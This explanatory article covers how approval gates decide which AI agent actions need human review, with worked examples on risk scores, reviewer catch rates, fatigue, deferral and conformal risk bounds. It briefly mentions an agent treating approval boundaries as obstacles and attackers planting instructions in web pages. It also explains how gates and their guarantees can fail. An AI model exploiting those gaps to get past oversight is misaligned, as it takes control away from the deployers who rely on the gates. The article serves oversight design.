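# Calibrated escalation policies: deciding which AI agent actions need human approval

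## What an escalation policy decides and how it is judged

An escalation policy determines whether software runs an action proposed by an AI agent, blocks it or holds it for a person to approve. Companies that deploy agents need one because agents now send email, change files, run commands and spend money. Approving every action would take up nearly all of a person's time, but without any approvals people would learn of mistakes only after they happened. Most deployments require approval for only some actions. Research on how to choose those actions draws on security engineering, which deals with who may do what, and on selective classification, a branch of statistics that studies when an automatic system should decline to decide a case by itself.

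### From proposal to execution

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an agent as a model that chooses its own steps and tools to reach a goal, whereas an ordinary program follows a script. The agent plans, acts, looks at the result, adjusts and repeats. For instance, an agent asked to file the receipts from a business trip transcribes each photo, extracts the amount, picks an expense category and submits the claim. If the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly limit, the agent may stop and ask whether it should look up the company's policy. A run is everything the agent does on one task, from the request to the final result.

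The model at the centre of this loop emits a structured request, known as a tool call, but does not execute it. Other software carries out the request and returns the result, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* lists the request's main fields as an identifier, the name of the tool and the input, which for an email tool might hold a recipient, a subject and a body. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines the category broadly, as any request from a model that makes an outside system read, write, compute or transmit something, so opening a file and making a payment both count as proposed actions.

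A gate is the software that applies the escalation policy after an agent requests an action and before the action runs. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* gives the example of a customer-support agent with a tool called cancel_order, which the developer has marked as needing approval. When the model requests the cancellation of order 123, the run records an interruption instead of cancelling the order, then returns the pending request with a saved state. Once someone approves or rejects the request, possibly hours later, the same run resumes from where it stopped. The wait needs a limit because, as AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* warns, agents without timeouts and a fallback stall indefinitely when no reviewer is available.

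An instruction in the prompt, such as "ask before sending", changes what the model tends to propose, but it is not a gate, because the model can still propose the email. Surapani and colleagues therefore want the check outside the model, and they compare six places to put it. A check close to the model has access to the user's request and the planned step, but some calls may bypass it. An operating-system sandbox is much harder to bypass and may well stop a command that wipes the disk, but it cannot determine whether the user authorised a particular email.

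People can also review an agent's work after the fact. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) lists this as a common pattern, along with approval in advance and halts triggered by signs of risk. Review afterwards suits a draft or a code change that someone can revert, but not a payment that has already left the account.

### Rules, judgment and scores

The oldest way to decide which actions need approval is by type of action. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) offers typical rules, such as requiring approval before an agent rewrites a code repository's history, emails anyone outside a trusted list, or makes a payment above a set amount. AWS recommends sorting actions into tiers by impact and reversibility. Low-risk, reversible actions run automatically, medium-risk ones run while an operator is notified, and high-risk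 or irreversible ones wait for approval.

Anyone can read fixed rules, and they give the same answer every time, but the type of an action is only a rough guide to its danger. Reading a sensitive file and sending an email may each be fine, but doing one after the other can leak the file. Rules that look inside a command also break easily. Anthropic calls such patterns fragile in its documentation for the coding agent Claude Code, and gives the example of a rule meant to confine a download command to one website. The rule fails to match if the command uses a different protocol, puts an option before the address or stores the address in a variable.

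A second model can judge each action in context instead. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a mode in which a separate agent reviews requests to act outside the sandbox. According to OpenAI, the reviewer weighs the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact. OpenAI separates the roles because the main agent is trained to complete the task and can treat an approval boundary as an obstacle. A separate reviewer can handle cases that no rule-writer foresaw, but it may be inconsistent. Cursor, which makes a coding tool with a similar reviewer, tested for cases that the reviewer allowed in six trials and blocked in four. The company usually traced this inconsistency to an underspecified policy or prompt.

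Ten verdicts, four of them "block", already give a crude score of 0.4. The remaining approach explicitly gives each proposed action a risk score, which is higher when the action looks more likely to do harm. The gate escalates actions that score above a set threshold. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) contains a simple hand-built version. Each tool has a base level from 0 (low) to 3 (critical), five factors can raise it at run time, and any action that ends at 2 or more needs approval. Creating one support ticket is low-risk, while creating fifty in a batch is medium-risk.

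Scores can come from a model's judgment instead of a formula. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude rated the risk of 998,481 tool calls from 1, where a failure would have no consequences, to 10, where it could cause substantial harm. That scale mostly measures how bad a failure would be, so a gate meant to limit how often harm occurs also needs some measure of likelihood.

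### Ranking and calibration

On a scale from 0 to 3, a level of 2 means only that an action ranks above those at level 1. It doesn't show how many actions at level 2 go wrong.

A score ranks actions well when harmful ones tend to score higher than safe ones. This is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen harmful action scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. A perfect ranking gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5. Calibration is a separate property, which a score has when its values match how often actions are harmful. For example, about 2% of the actions scored 2% turn out to be harmful.

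A score can rank actions well without being calibrated, and vice versa. Halving every value of a calibrated score doesn't change the order of the actions or the AUROC, but actions scored 1% now prove harmful 2% of the time. If 0.5% of all proposed actions are harmful and the software scores every action 0.5%, the score is calibrated but useless to a gate, because no threshold can separate one action from another.

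Miscalibration is harmful because it moves the threshold without anyone noticing. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) model an agent that estimates its probability of being right and escalates when the estimate falls below a cut-off τ. If its estimates are too high by a constant μ, the effective cut-off is τ − μ. Similarly, risk scores that are too low raise the effective risk threshold. If every score is one percentage point too low, a deployer who sets the threshold at 2% lets through actions with up to a 3% chance of harm. In a process where one action in 200 is harmful, that one-point error is twice the average risk.

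A deployer with a record of past actions and their outcomes can try different thresholds on that record and count how many harmful actions each would have let through. The score then only has to rank actions by risk. If it ranks them poorly, the gate must stop more safe actions to catch the same share of harmful ones.

### Counting harm

In a hypothetical deployment, agents propose 10,000 actions a day, and 50 of them are harmful, meaning that a fully informed deployer would have stopped them. The gate escalates 400 actions, including 40 of the harmful ones. The other 9,600 run without review, and 10 of those are harmful.

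The escalation rate is the share of proposed actions sent to a person, here 400/10,000 = 4%. The damage that gets past the gate can be expressed in two ways. Write $h_i = 1$ if action $i$ is harmful and 0 otherwise, $s_i$ for its risk score, $t$ for the threshold and $N$ for the number of proposed actions. The bracket $\mathbb{1}[s_i \le t]$ equals 1 when the action runs without review. Then

$$\text{executed-harm rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i\,\mathbb{1}[s_i \le t] \qquad\qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i\,\mathbb{1}[s_i \le t]}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[s_i \le t]}$$

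The executed-harm rate divides the number of unreviewed harmful actions by the number of all proposals, giving 10/10,000 = 0.10%. Selective risk divides it by the number of actions that ran without review, which gives 10/9,600 = 0.104%. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) calls the executed-harm rate "generalized risk" and explains the difference as one between joint and conditional probability. The executed-harm rate is the probability that an action is harmful and runs without review, while selective risk is the probability that an action is harmful given that it ran without review.

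The executed-harm rate and selective risk are nearly equal here because the gate escalates so few actions. Selective risk is the executed-harm rate divided by one minus the escalation rate, so the two diverge as the gate escalates more. The comparison below shows the example gate alongside average results for gates that choose which actions to escalate at random.

| Gate | Actions escalated | Harmful actions run without review | Executed-harm rate | Selective risk |
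|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| Running example | 400 | 10 | 0.10% | 0.104% |
| Random choice of 80% | 8,000 | 10 | 0.10% | 0.50% |
| Random choice of 98% | 9,800 | 1 | 0.01% | 0.50% |
| Escalates everything | 10,000 | 0 | 0% | undefined |

A gate with no skill can reach any executed-harm rate if someone reviews enough actions. The random gate with 8,000 escalations is as good as the one with 400 if executed harm is the only measure. The random gate's lack of skill shows in its selective risk, because the actions it lets through are, on average, as dangerous as proposed actions overall.

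Selective risk can also mislead, because it can rise when no additional harm gets through. Suppose the deployer in the running example lowers the threshold, and the gate now escalates 1,000 more actions, all of them safe. The same 10 harmful actions run, but selective risk rises from 0.104% to 10/8,600 = 0.116%. The executed-harm rate stays at 0.10%. Lowering the threshold can never raise that rate, because the denominator is fixed and the number of harmful actions that get through cannot grow. A deployer who cares about the total damage in a day should therefore use the executed-harm rate, together with the escalation rate. Selective risk is more useful for judging how far to trust an action that has already gone through.

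Both formulas count every harmful action equally, whether it sends an invitation to the wrong person or deletes a database. A deployer can replace $h_i$ with a loss that reflects severity, but must then assign numbers to severity.

The catch rate, which neither figure includes, is the share of escalated harmful actions that the reviewer stops. If it were 75% in the running example, the reviewer would stop 30 of the 40 and approve 10. With the 10 that never reached review, 20 harmful actions would run each day, twice what the executed-harm rate records. The work is also dull, since 360 of the 400 escalated actions are safe, and at a minute each the reviews take six hours and forty minutes. Surapani and colleagues caution that too many confirmations lead people to approve mechanically. If that happens, lowering the threshold could send more harmful actions to review but reduce the share that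 the reviewer stops.

### What a proven bound would add

A deployer can measure all of these rates for any policy, including a list of rules or a model's verdicts. But rules and verdicts lack an adjustable setting that comes with a guarantee. In work on classifiers that may abstain, the guarantee can take several forms. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) distinguishes between a model that assigns a penalty to each abstention, one that caps the risk, and one that fixes the share of cases the classifier must decide. For an agent, these correspond to a penalty for using a reviewer's time, a limit on harm, and a daily quota of reviews.

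Methods exist for keeping risk under the ceiling. *Trading via Selective Classification* (2021) describes an algorithm that takes labelled past cases, a target risk and a confidence level, then searches for a cut-off that keeps selective risk under the target with that confidence while abstaining as little as possible. Conformal risk control, a more recent relative, uses a calibration set of past actions with known outcomes to set a threshold that keeps expected loss within a risk budget. This budget, written α (alpha), is the highest rate of harm the deployer agrees to accept. The method does not require a calibrated score, even though it uses a calibration set.

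A threshold with a proven bound would not make rules redundant. Surapani and colleagues insist that risk scores must not replace fixed checks for constraints that allow no exceptions, such as a ban on sending personal data outside the company without explicit approval. The many remaining actions are permitted in principle but occasionally disastrous. For these, the question is whether such a threshold lets through less harm than rules or a model's judgment would, given the same amount of human attention.

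The answer depends on conditions that agents may not meet. Conformal risk control assumes exchangeability, meaning that shuffling past and future cases would not change their joint probabilities. Actions within a run depend on one another, which already makes this assumption doubtful. A new model, a new tool or an attacker who plants instructions in a web page also causes distribution shift, a change in the kinds of cases between calibration and use. Someone also has to determine which past actions were harmful, including those that ran without review.

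## Theory: when a human review is worth its cost

A risk budget caps the harm that a gate may let through. One way to set the cap is to compare the small loss from every review with the large but occasional loss from a harmful action. The gate should then require a review whenever doing so leads to a lower loss on average.

### Chow's reject option

C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, worked out this rule for machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents. Agrawala (1977), in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, reprinted the two papers in which Chow developed it, from 1957 and 1970. A machine that meets a smudged character can either name its best guess or reject the character, which then goes to a rescan or a manual inspection. Chow gave each result a cost: $W_c$ for a correct reading, $W_r$ for a rejection and $W_e$ for an error,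 in rising order. Expected cost is lowest when the machine rejects every character whose best guess has a probability below $1 - t$, where

$$t = \frac{W_r - W_c}{W_e - W_c}$$

If a correct reading carries no penalty and an error carries ten times the penalty of a rejection, $t$ is 0.1. The machine should then reject anything it is less than 90% sure of.

Rejection also removes readings that would have been right. In one of Chow's examples, two equally common classes produce overlapping measurements, and a machine that must always answer gets one case in eight wrong. It can avoid every error by rejecting the whole overlap, but it then rejects three cases in eight, two of which it would have got right. Each further rejection removes fewer errors as errors become rarer. Chow's 1970 paper proves that, at threshold $t$, each additional rejection removes about $t$ errors. For a gate with a cut-off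 of 0.2%, 1,000 extra reviews would therefore bring about two more harmful actions to a person.

The same paper proves that the error rate cannot exceed $t$, so a cut-off derived from costs also limits the error rate. Chow could calculate the error rate from the rejection curve alone, without checking which readings were wrong. Similarly, adding up the risk scores of all the actions an agent ran without review gives the expected number of harmful ones.

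Both results depend on correct probabilities. If the scores are too low, so is the sum, and the error can't be detected from the escalation record alone. According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class. Similarly, a gate could use different thresholds for payments and shell commands if its scores are too high for one and too low for the other.

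The rule only requires a score that puts each of the agent's actions on the correct side of the cut-off. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two classes and a rejection cost of 0.2, where the classifier answers if either class has a probability above 0.8 and abstains otherwise, so it makes no difference whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96. Putting actions on the correct side is still hard when the cut-off is around 0.2%, because 1,000 similar past actions would include about one harmful action at a risk of 0.1% and about three at 0.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

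### The cut-off for approvals

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju apply the rule to language-model agents, which they also tested with explicit costs. An escalation costs $c_\ell$ in human labour, and a wrong action costs $c_w$. They prove that the best policy for a calibrated agent is to act only when its estimated probability of being right is at least $1 - c_\ell/c_w$. If an error costs four times as much as a review, this threshold is 75%.

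In their model, as in Chow's, a case that reaches a person costs the labour and nothing more. But a person who is asked to approve an agent's command may approve a harmful one, so the formula needs a catch rate. Let $p$ be the probability that an action is harmful, $H$ the loss if a harmful action runs, $R$ the cost of a review and $d$ the catch rate. Running the action without review has an expected cost of $pH$. Asking first costs $R$, plus the harm that the reviewer misses, $(1-d)pH$. Asking is cheaper when $R + (1-d)pH < pH$, which simplifies to

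$$p > \frac{R}{dH}$$

Put differently, a review prevents $dpH$ of harm on average and is worthwhile when that exceeds its price.

In the running example, suppose a review costs $2 and a harmful action costs $1,000. A perfect reviewer, who catches every harmful action, gives a cut-off of 2/1,000 = 0.2%. A weak reviewer who stops only 13.6% of harmful actions, the rate in one experiment on human reviewers, gives a cut-off of 2/(0.136 × 1,000), or about 1.5%. Fewer actions are therefore worth showing to a weaker reviewer. This may surprise deployers who would respond to missed harm by asking for more reviews.

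Reviewers also refuse safe actions. If they refuse a share $f$ of the safe actions they see, and each wrong refusal costs $C$, then asking costs an extra $f(1-p)C$ and the condition becomes

$$p > \frac{R + fC}{dH + fC}$$

If a reviewer refuses 5% of safe actions and each refusal loses $20, the cut-off rises from 0.2% to 0.3% for the reviewer who catches everything and from 1.5% to 2.2% for the weak reviewer.

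These cut-offs assume that every harmful action costs the same. When losses differ, and leaving wrong refusals aside, the gate should send an action to review if its expected loss, $pH$, exceeds $R/d$, which is $2 for the perfect reviewer and about $14.70 for the weak one. A calendar invitation with a 10% chance of a $10 mistake has an expected loss of $1, so it should run without review. A payment with a 0.01% chance of losing $50,000 is a thousand times less likely to go wrong, but its expected loss is $5, so it should go to the perfect reviewer but not to the weak one.

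A gate can also block an action without asking anyone. Blocking costs nothing if the action is harmful and $C$ if it is safe, so its expected cost is $(1-p)C$. If $C$ is again $20 and reviewers never refuse a safe action, asking the perfect reviewer is cheapest for any action with a risk between 0.2% and 90%. With the weak reviewer, asking is cheapest only between about 1.5% and 2.0%. Below that range the action should run, and above it the gate should block. If the weak reviewer also refuses 5% of safe actions, no action is worth showing to that reviewer. The exact figures depend on the assumed $20, but the weak reviewer's range is narrow because that reviewer lets most of the harm through.

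### A day's costs

The expected results below are for the running example's 10,000 daily actions, with each review costing $2 and each harmful action costing $1,000, not counting wrong refusals.

| Policy | Reviews | Harmful actions carried out, perfect reviewer | Total cost, perfect reviewer | Harmful actions carried out, weak reviewer | Total cost, weak reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 50 | $50,000 | 50 | $50,000 |
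| Gate | 400 | 10 | $10,800 | 44.6 | $45,360 |
| Ask about everything | 10,000 | 0 | $20,000 | 43.2 | $63,200 |

Asking the weak reviewer about every action is worse than never asking. The reviews cost $20,000, and the reviewer still approves about 43 of the 50 harmful actions. An average action has a 0.5% chance of harm, so a weak review costs $2 and prevents an average of $0.68 of harm. A perfect review would prevent $5. Reviewing everything is better than never asking only if the reviewer catches more than 40% of harmful actions.

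The gate is still worth running with the weak reviewer, because one in ten escalated actions is harmful and each $2 review prevents $13.60 of harm on average. But making the gate stricter would not be worth the cost with this reviewer. If the deployer lowered the threshold to send 1,000 more actions to review, the extra reviews would cost $2,000. Only 10 harmful actions remain among the 9,600 that the gate lets through, so even if the extra 1,000 included all 10, the weak reviewer would prevent only $1,360 of harm. With the perfect reviewer, the change would be worth its cost if the extra actions included more than two harmful ones.

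### Harm that a bound on unreviewed actions leaves out

The gate's executed-harm rate doesn't depend on what reviewers decide, so it is 0.10% with either reviewer, and a guarantee that it stays at or below 0.10% would hold for both. But the weak reviewer approves about 35 of the 40 harmful actions shown. Together with the 10 that are never shown, about 45 of the day's 50 harmful actions still happen.

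The gap follows from simple arithmetic. Write $\pi$ for the share of proposed actions that are harmful, $E$ for the executed-harm rate and $T$ for the total rate of harm after review. The gate sends a share $\pi - E$ to the reviewer, who misses $1-d$ of it, so

$$T = E + (1-d)(\pi - E) = (1-d)\pi + dE$$

The threshold affects only the last term. With the weak reviewer, $T$ is 0.432% + 0.136 × 0.10%, or about 0.446%. Halving the executed-harm rate to 0.05% would lower the total only to 0.439%, and no threshold could bring it below 0.432%. To keep total harm at or below 0.10%, a deployer would need a reviewer with a catch rate of at least 80%, even if the gate escalated everything.

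A deployer could instead define the loss as harm after review and try to bound that. The calibration set would then have to record reviewers' decisions as well as which actions were harmful. Reviewers would also have to be as careful under the new threshold as they were under the old one, which is a stronger assumption about reviewers than the bound on unreviewed harm requires.

Any threshold also implies a dollar cost for a harmful action. With $2 reviews and a perfect reviewer, a threshold of 0.2% implies a cost of $1,000. With the weak reviewer, the same threshold implies about $7,350. Deployers who dislike putting a price on harm can still calculate the figure their risk budget implies and check whether they find it plausible.

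### Learning to defer

So far $d$ has been a single number, but people are better at spotting some mistakes than others. Suppose a shell command has a 3% chance of causing $1,000 of harm, and the reviewer would notice the problem one time in ten. Reviewing it prevents $3 of harm on average. Now suppose an email has a 1% chance of causing the same amount of harm, and the reviewer would notice the problem eight times in ten. Reviewing the email prevents $8 of harm on average, so it is a better use of the reviewer's time, but a gate that ranks actions by risk alone would put the shell command first.

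Learning to defer is the branch of machine learning that deals with this problem. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, trace it to a 2018 paper by Madras and colleagues, who objected that Chow-style rejection ignores how well the human would do. Madras and colleagues trained a classifier and a deferral rule together and counted human errors in the training loss. If $g(x)$ is 1 when the person decides case $x$ and 0 when the classifier does, the quantity to minimise is

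$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,g(x)\,\mathbb{1}[\text{person wrong}] + (1-g(x))\,\mathbb{1}[\text{classifier wrong}]\,\big]$$

The best rule gives each case to the classifier or a human reviewer, whichever is more likely to be right. A case that is hard for the classifier should stay with it if the reviewer is more likely than the classifier to get it wrong.

Training cannot easily minimise a count of errors, because the count changes in jumps, so researchers minimise a smoother substitute. Mozannar and Sontag showed in 2020 that the substitute used by Madras and colleagues does not always lead to the best rule, even with unlimited data. They proposed one that does, and it performed better in tests. Verma and Nalisnick found in 2022 that this new substitute gave miscalibrated estimates of how often the expert was right. This would be a serious fault in an approval gate, which would use that estimate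 as $d$.

Researchers also disagree about whether to train the classifier and the deferral rule together. Mozannar and Sontag argue that the classifier should specialise in the cases it will keep. Alves and colleagues reply that such a classifier does worst on the cases it normally passes to a reviewer, so the system fails when no reviewer is available. Most people who deploy agents face a simpler problem, because they take the agent as given and train only the deferral rule.

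Either way, someone has to collect examples of human decisions. Standard methods for teams need every person's decision on every training case, which uses up the attention that deferral is meant to save. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) gives an algorithm that chooses which experts to consult during training. If one of the rules the model can learn fits the data perfectly, the expected number of consultations grows roughly with the square root of the number of cases, instead of with the number of cases times the number of experts.

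### Scarce reviewers

Even a good deferral rule can overload a reviewer when it decides each case separately. If one reviewer outperforms everyone else on every case, the rule sends that reviewer all of them.

DeCCaF, the system that Alves and colleagues built at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, adds limits on each person's workload. One model estimates the probability that a case is fraudulent. Another estimates how likely each analyst is to judge the case correctly, and can be trained with only one analyst's decision per case. A solver then assigns a whole batch of cases at once to minimize expected cost within the workload limits. The system can give the two types of error different costs, which matters because missing a fraud usually costs much more than turning away an honest customer.

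The tests of DeCCaF used teams of nine simulated analysts and synthetic bank-account applications modelled on real ones. Of the synthetic applications, 1.1% were fraudulent. In one typical setting, rejecting every flagged application cost 4.79 units per 100 cases, and leaving every decision to the classifier cost 4.58. Random assignment within the workload limits reduced the cost to 4.0, an earlier learning-to-defer method to 3.63, and DeCCaF to 3.4. DeCCaF was significantly better than the earlier method in five of six settings, and the average saving was 8.4%.

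In the sixth setting, DeCCaF did no better than random assignment. In that setting and one other, neither method could rank the cases by how likely an analyst was to be right (AUROC below 0.5). The gain from modelling reviewers therefore depends on whether their mistakes are predictable. Simulated analysts can't show how predictable real analysts' mistakes are, because the simulated mistakes follow a formula.

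A workload limit changes what $R$ means. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) prove in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* that when each person or model may take only a fixed share of the cases, the best policy subtracts a separate constant from each one's expected accuracy and picks the highest result. Each constant is a shadow price, the value of the best alternative use of that person's or model's time. With one reviewer and one AI system, the reviewer should get the cases where human judgment adds most, up to the limit.

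For a gate, this means ranking actions by $dpH$, the harm that a review would prevent. If the reviewer has time for 100 reviews a day, and the hundredth most valuable one would prevent $30 of harm, each review effectively costs $30 instead of the $2 of labour. For a perfect reviewer and a $1,000 harm, the cut-off probability then rises from 0.2% to 3%.

Nobody knows the shadow price in advance, so Wu and colleagues estimate it with a running tally. The tally for each person or model rises when the policy assigns more than the allotted share and falls when it assigns less, and the policy subtracts a multiple of the tally from the estimated accuracy. This lowers the score of an overused person or model until the load evens out. Wu and colleagues report that, across image, text and tabular tasks, such policies consistently beat assignment that ignored the content of each case.

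A deployer can fix either the escalation threshold or the reviewer's workload in advance, but not both, because the number of proposed actions varies. If agents propose twice as many actions as usual, a gate with a fixed threshold escalates 800 actions instead of 400. The executed-harm rate stays the same, but the reviewer cannot keep up. A gate that always escalates the 400 riskiest actions keeps the workload constant but lets more harm through.

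Reviews also take time, and each new request delays the ones behind it. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) model a system that either accepts a language model's answer or queues the question for an expert. Each question adds a small cost for every round it waits. They prove that the system should defer when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of the review plus the expected cost of the extra congestion.

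In the experiments, an error carries a penalty of 1, a review 0.25 and each round of waiting 0.03, and the expert finishes a case in 35% of rounds. Without the waiting penalty, the system should defer to the expert whenever the model's accuracy is below 75%. Adding the penalty lowers that cut-off to at most about 69%, and it falls further as the queue grows. The queue holds eight questions, and when it is full, the next answer goes out without review. A deployer whose agent moves money might prefer to block the action at that point.

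Saketos and colleagues also address a problem that affects any gate, which is that the system learns whether an answer was right only if an expert reviews it. If early results make a confidence level look safer than it is, the system stops deferring to the expert at that level and never collects the data that would correct the mistake. Their algorithm therefore assumes the lowest accuracy consistent with the data so far, so it sends more answers for review when it has little data.

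They tested the algorithm with small Qwen models, using agreement among 20 generated answers as the confidence score. On two sets of mathematics problems, where agreement was informative, trusting the score worked about as well as the algorithm over 100,000 rounds. Agreement predicted accuracy poorly on a set of medical exam questions, where one model was right only 79% of the time when all 20 answers agreed. Trusting the score there led to 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best version of the algorithm. All these results assume that the expert is always right. They also assume that the system can't control the order of reviews, whereas an earlier model by Lykouris and Weng (2025) schedules the reviews as well.

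Reviewers tire as they handle more cases, so $d$ depends on the threshold. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when the typical workload was 50. They simulate reviewers whose accuracy improves as they warm up, then declines with every further case. In one example curve, accuracy peaks at 95% and ends at 50%. If a reviewer's catch rate followed that curve, the cut-off in the running example would rise from about 0.2% at the peak to 0.4% at the end of the session.

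Zhang and colleagues trained a deferral policy that accounts for how many cases the person has already handled, and it was more accurate than policies that assume the person's performance stays constant. The fatigue was simulated, so the result shows that allowing for fatigue helps where it exists, but not how quickly people tire of approving an agent's actions.

A stricter gate can increase total harm by tiring the reviewer. Suppose a reviewer sees 400 actions a day and catches 75% of the harmful ones, and 20 harmful actions still run in total. The deployer then lowers the threshold, so the gate escalates 2,000 actions, including 48 harmful ones, and the catch rate drops to 50%. Two harmful actions now run without review, and the reviewer approves another 24. The executed-harm rate, which counts only harmful actions that run without review, falls from 0.10% to 0.02%, but total harm rises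 from 20 actions to 26. The stricter gate reduces total harm only if the reviewer catches more than 62.5% of the escalated harmful actions despite having five times the workload.

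## Theory: how a calibration set turns a risk score into a bound

A cut-off derived from costs is only as reliable as the probabilities used to set it. Conformal methods instead use a record of past actions whose outcomes someone has checked. The proof relies on counting these actions rather than modelling how the agent behaves, so the strength of the bound depends heavily on how many the record holds.

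### Exchangeability and split conformal prediction

Suppose a deployer has risk scores for 999 past actions, and one more action arrives. If the 1,000 actions are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them was equally probable, and no scores are tied, the new action's score is equally likely to hold any rank. It therefore has exactly a 1% chance of being among the ten highest, whatever the distribution of scores. Independent draws from one unchanging source are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck.

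Split conformal prediction uses this fact to put a margin of error around any model's predictions. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who wants to tell a patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. A statistician fits a model to one part of the data on past patients and measures how far its predictions miss on the rest. With 999 patients in the second part and a target of 95%, the margin is the 950th smallest miss. The next patient's miss is equally likely to take any of 1,000 ranks, so it falls within the margin at least 95% of the time. A poor model makes the margin wider, but the next patient's miss still falls within it at least 95% of the time.

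### The conformal risk control rule

A gate has no range of values to report. What matters is the harm it lets through. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method to any bounded loss that never grows as a system becomes more cautious. For a gate, the loss on past action $i$ at threshold $t$ is

$$L_i(t) = h_i\,\mathbb{1}[s_i \le t]$$

This equals 1 if the action was harmful and would have run without review, and 0 otherwise. Its average over all proposed actions is the executed-harm rate. Raising the threshold can turn a 0 into a 1 but never a 1 into a 0. (The original paper uses a parameter that runs the other way, so that higher values mean more caution.)

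The deployer then picks the highest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(t) + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

If no threshold meets this condition, the gate escalates every action. Under this rule, the probability that the next action is harmful and runs without review is at most α. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) derives an equivalent form that needs no explicit threshold. When a new action arrives, the gate counts the harmful past actions that scored no higher than the new one, adds one, divides by $n+1$, and runs the action if the result is at most α.

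The extra 1 stands for the new action, whose outcome is not yet known. The rule assumes the worst case, that the action is harmful and executed, and the proof depends on this assumption. An observer who already knew the outcome could pick the highest threshold, $t^*$, at which the average loss over all $n+1$ actions is at most α. The deployer's threshold cannot be higher than $t^*$, because the deployer counts a loss of 1 for the new action, while the observer counts its true loss, which is 0 or 1. Since the loss never falls as the threshold rises, the new action's loss at the deployer's threshold is no greater than its loss at $t^*$.

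Because the $n+1$ actions in the pool are exchangeable, the new action is equally likely to be any one of them. The observer's threshold $t^*$ depends on which actions are in the pool but not on their order, so the new action's expected loss at $t^*$ is the pool's average loss, which is at most α by construction.

The bound is also fairly tight. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at most $2/(n+1)$ below α if the draws are independent, no scores are tied, and the budget is strict enough to force some caution. In a test on images of gut polyps, they set a 10% budget for the share of polyp pixels that a model misses and calibrated on 1,000 images. The average share missed over 1,000 random splits of the data was 9.87%. When they calibrated on 4,000 photographs of everyday objects, with the same budget for missed objects, the average was 9.96%.

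The proof works for any score, even random numbers, although random numbers would make the gate escalate far more actions. Bai and Jin show that when the calibration set is large, the best score ranks actions by expected harm divided by the reward from running them. If two actions each have a 1% chance of harm, but running the first saves a reviewer ten minutes and running the second saves one, the first should have priority to run without approval.

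### What 999 past actions can certify

With $n = 999$, the denominator is 1,000. A 1% budget therefore allows at most nine harmful executions in the record, because their number plus one cannot exceed 10. The deployer sorts the harmful past actions by score and sets the threshold just below the tenth lowest score.

Suppose, though, that only five of the 999 actions were harmful, which is about what the running example's rate of 0.5% would produce. Letting every action through gives (5 + 1)/1,000 = 0.6%, which is within the 1% budget, so the highest possible threshold qualifies and the gate escalates nothing. At that harm rate, about 97% of calibration sets of this size would lead to the same result. The guarantee is valid because the agent stays within the budget even without a gate. A deployer could therefore truthfully advertise a mathematical guarantee of at most 1% harm while reviewing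 no actions.

A budget therefore reduces harm only if it is below the agent's ungated harm rate, which the deployer should estimate first. In the running example, the budget would have to be below 0.5%.

With a budget of 0.1%, the extra 1 uses up the whole budget, so the threshold has to be below the score of every harmful action in the record. One harmful action with a very low risk score, or one safe action mislabelled as harmful, can then force the gate to escalate almost everything. No threshold satisfies the rule for a budget below 0.1%, because the extra 1 gives 1/1,000 even if no past action was harmful. A gate with a budget of 0.05% would therefore have to escalate every action. In general, the smallest budget that $n$ past actions can support is $1/(n+1)$.

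This limit becomes stricter as the maximum possible loss grows. The method accepts any loss with a known maximum $B$, which replaces the extra 1 in the rule. If the worst action could lose $50,000, a deployer with 999 past actions cannot certify a budget below $50 per action, and would need at least 49,999 past actions to certify $1. By comparison, in the running example, where each harmful action costs $1,000, the expected loss with no gate is only $5 per action.

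### From an average to a stated confidence

The conformal risk control bound averages over both the next action and the past actions that ended up in the calibration set, but a deployer normally calibrates once and keeps the result.

In the running example, the budget is 0.1% and the record holds 999 past actions. The threshold sits just below the lowest-scoring harmful action in the record, so the amount of harm below it depends on which actions happened to be sampled. If the scores have no ties, the true executed-harm rate exceeds a value $x$ with probability $(1-x)^{999}$, for any $x$ below the ungated rate of 0.5%. So 37% of calibration sets produce a gate that exceeds the 0.1% budget, and 5% produce one with a rate above 0.3%. The average is still just under 0.1%, because the other sets produce much safer gates.

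A larger record narrows the spread of the true rate. With 9,999 past actions, the same budget allows nine harmful executions, and the chance that the true rate is more than double the budget falls from 14% to about 0.5%. The chance that it exceeds the budget remains about 46%, because the rule targets the budget itself rather than a rate safely below it.

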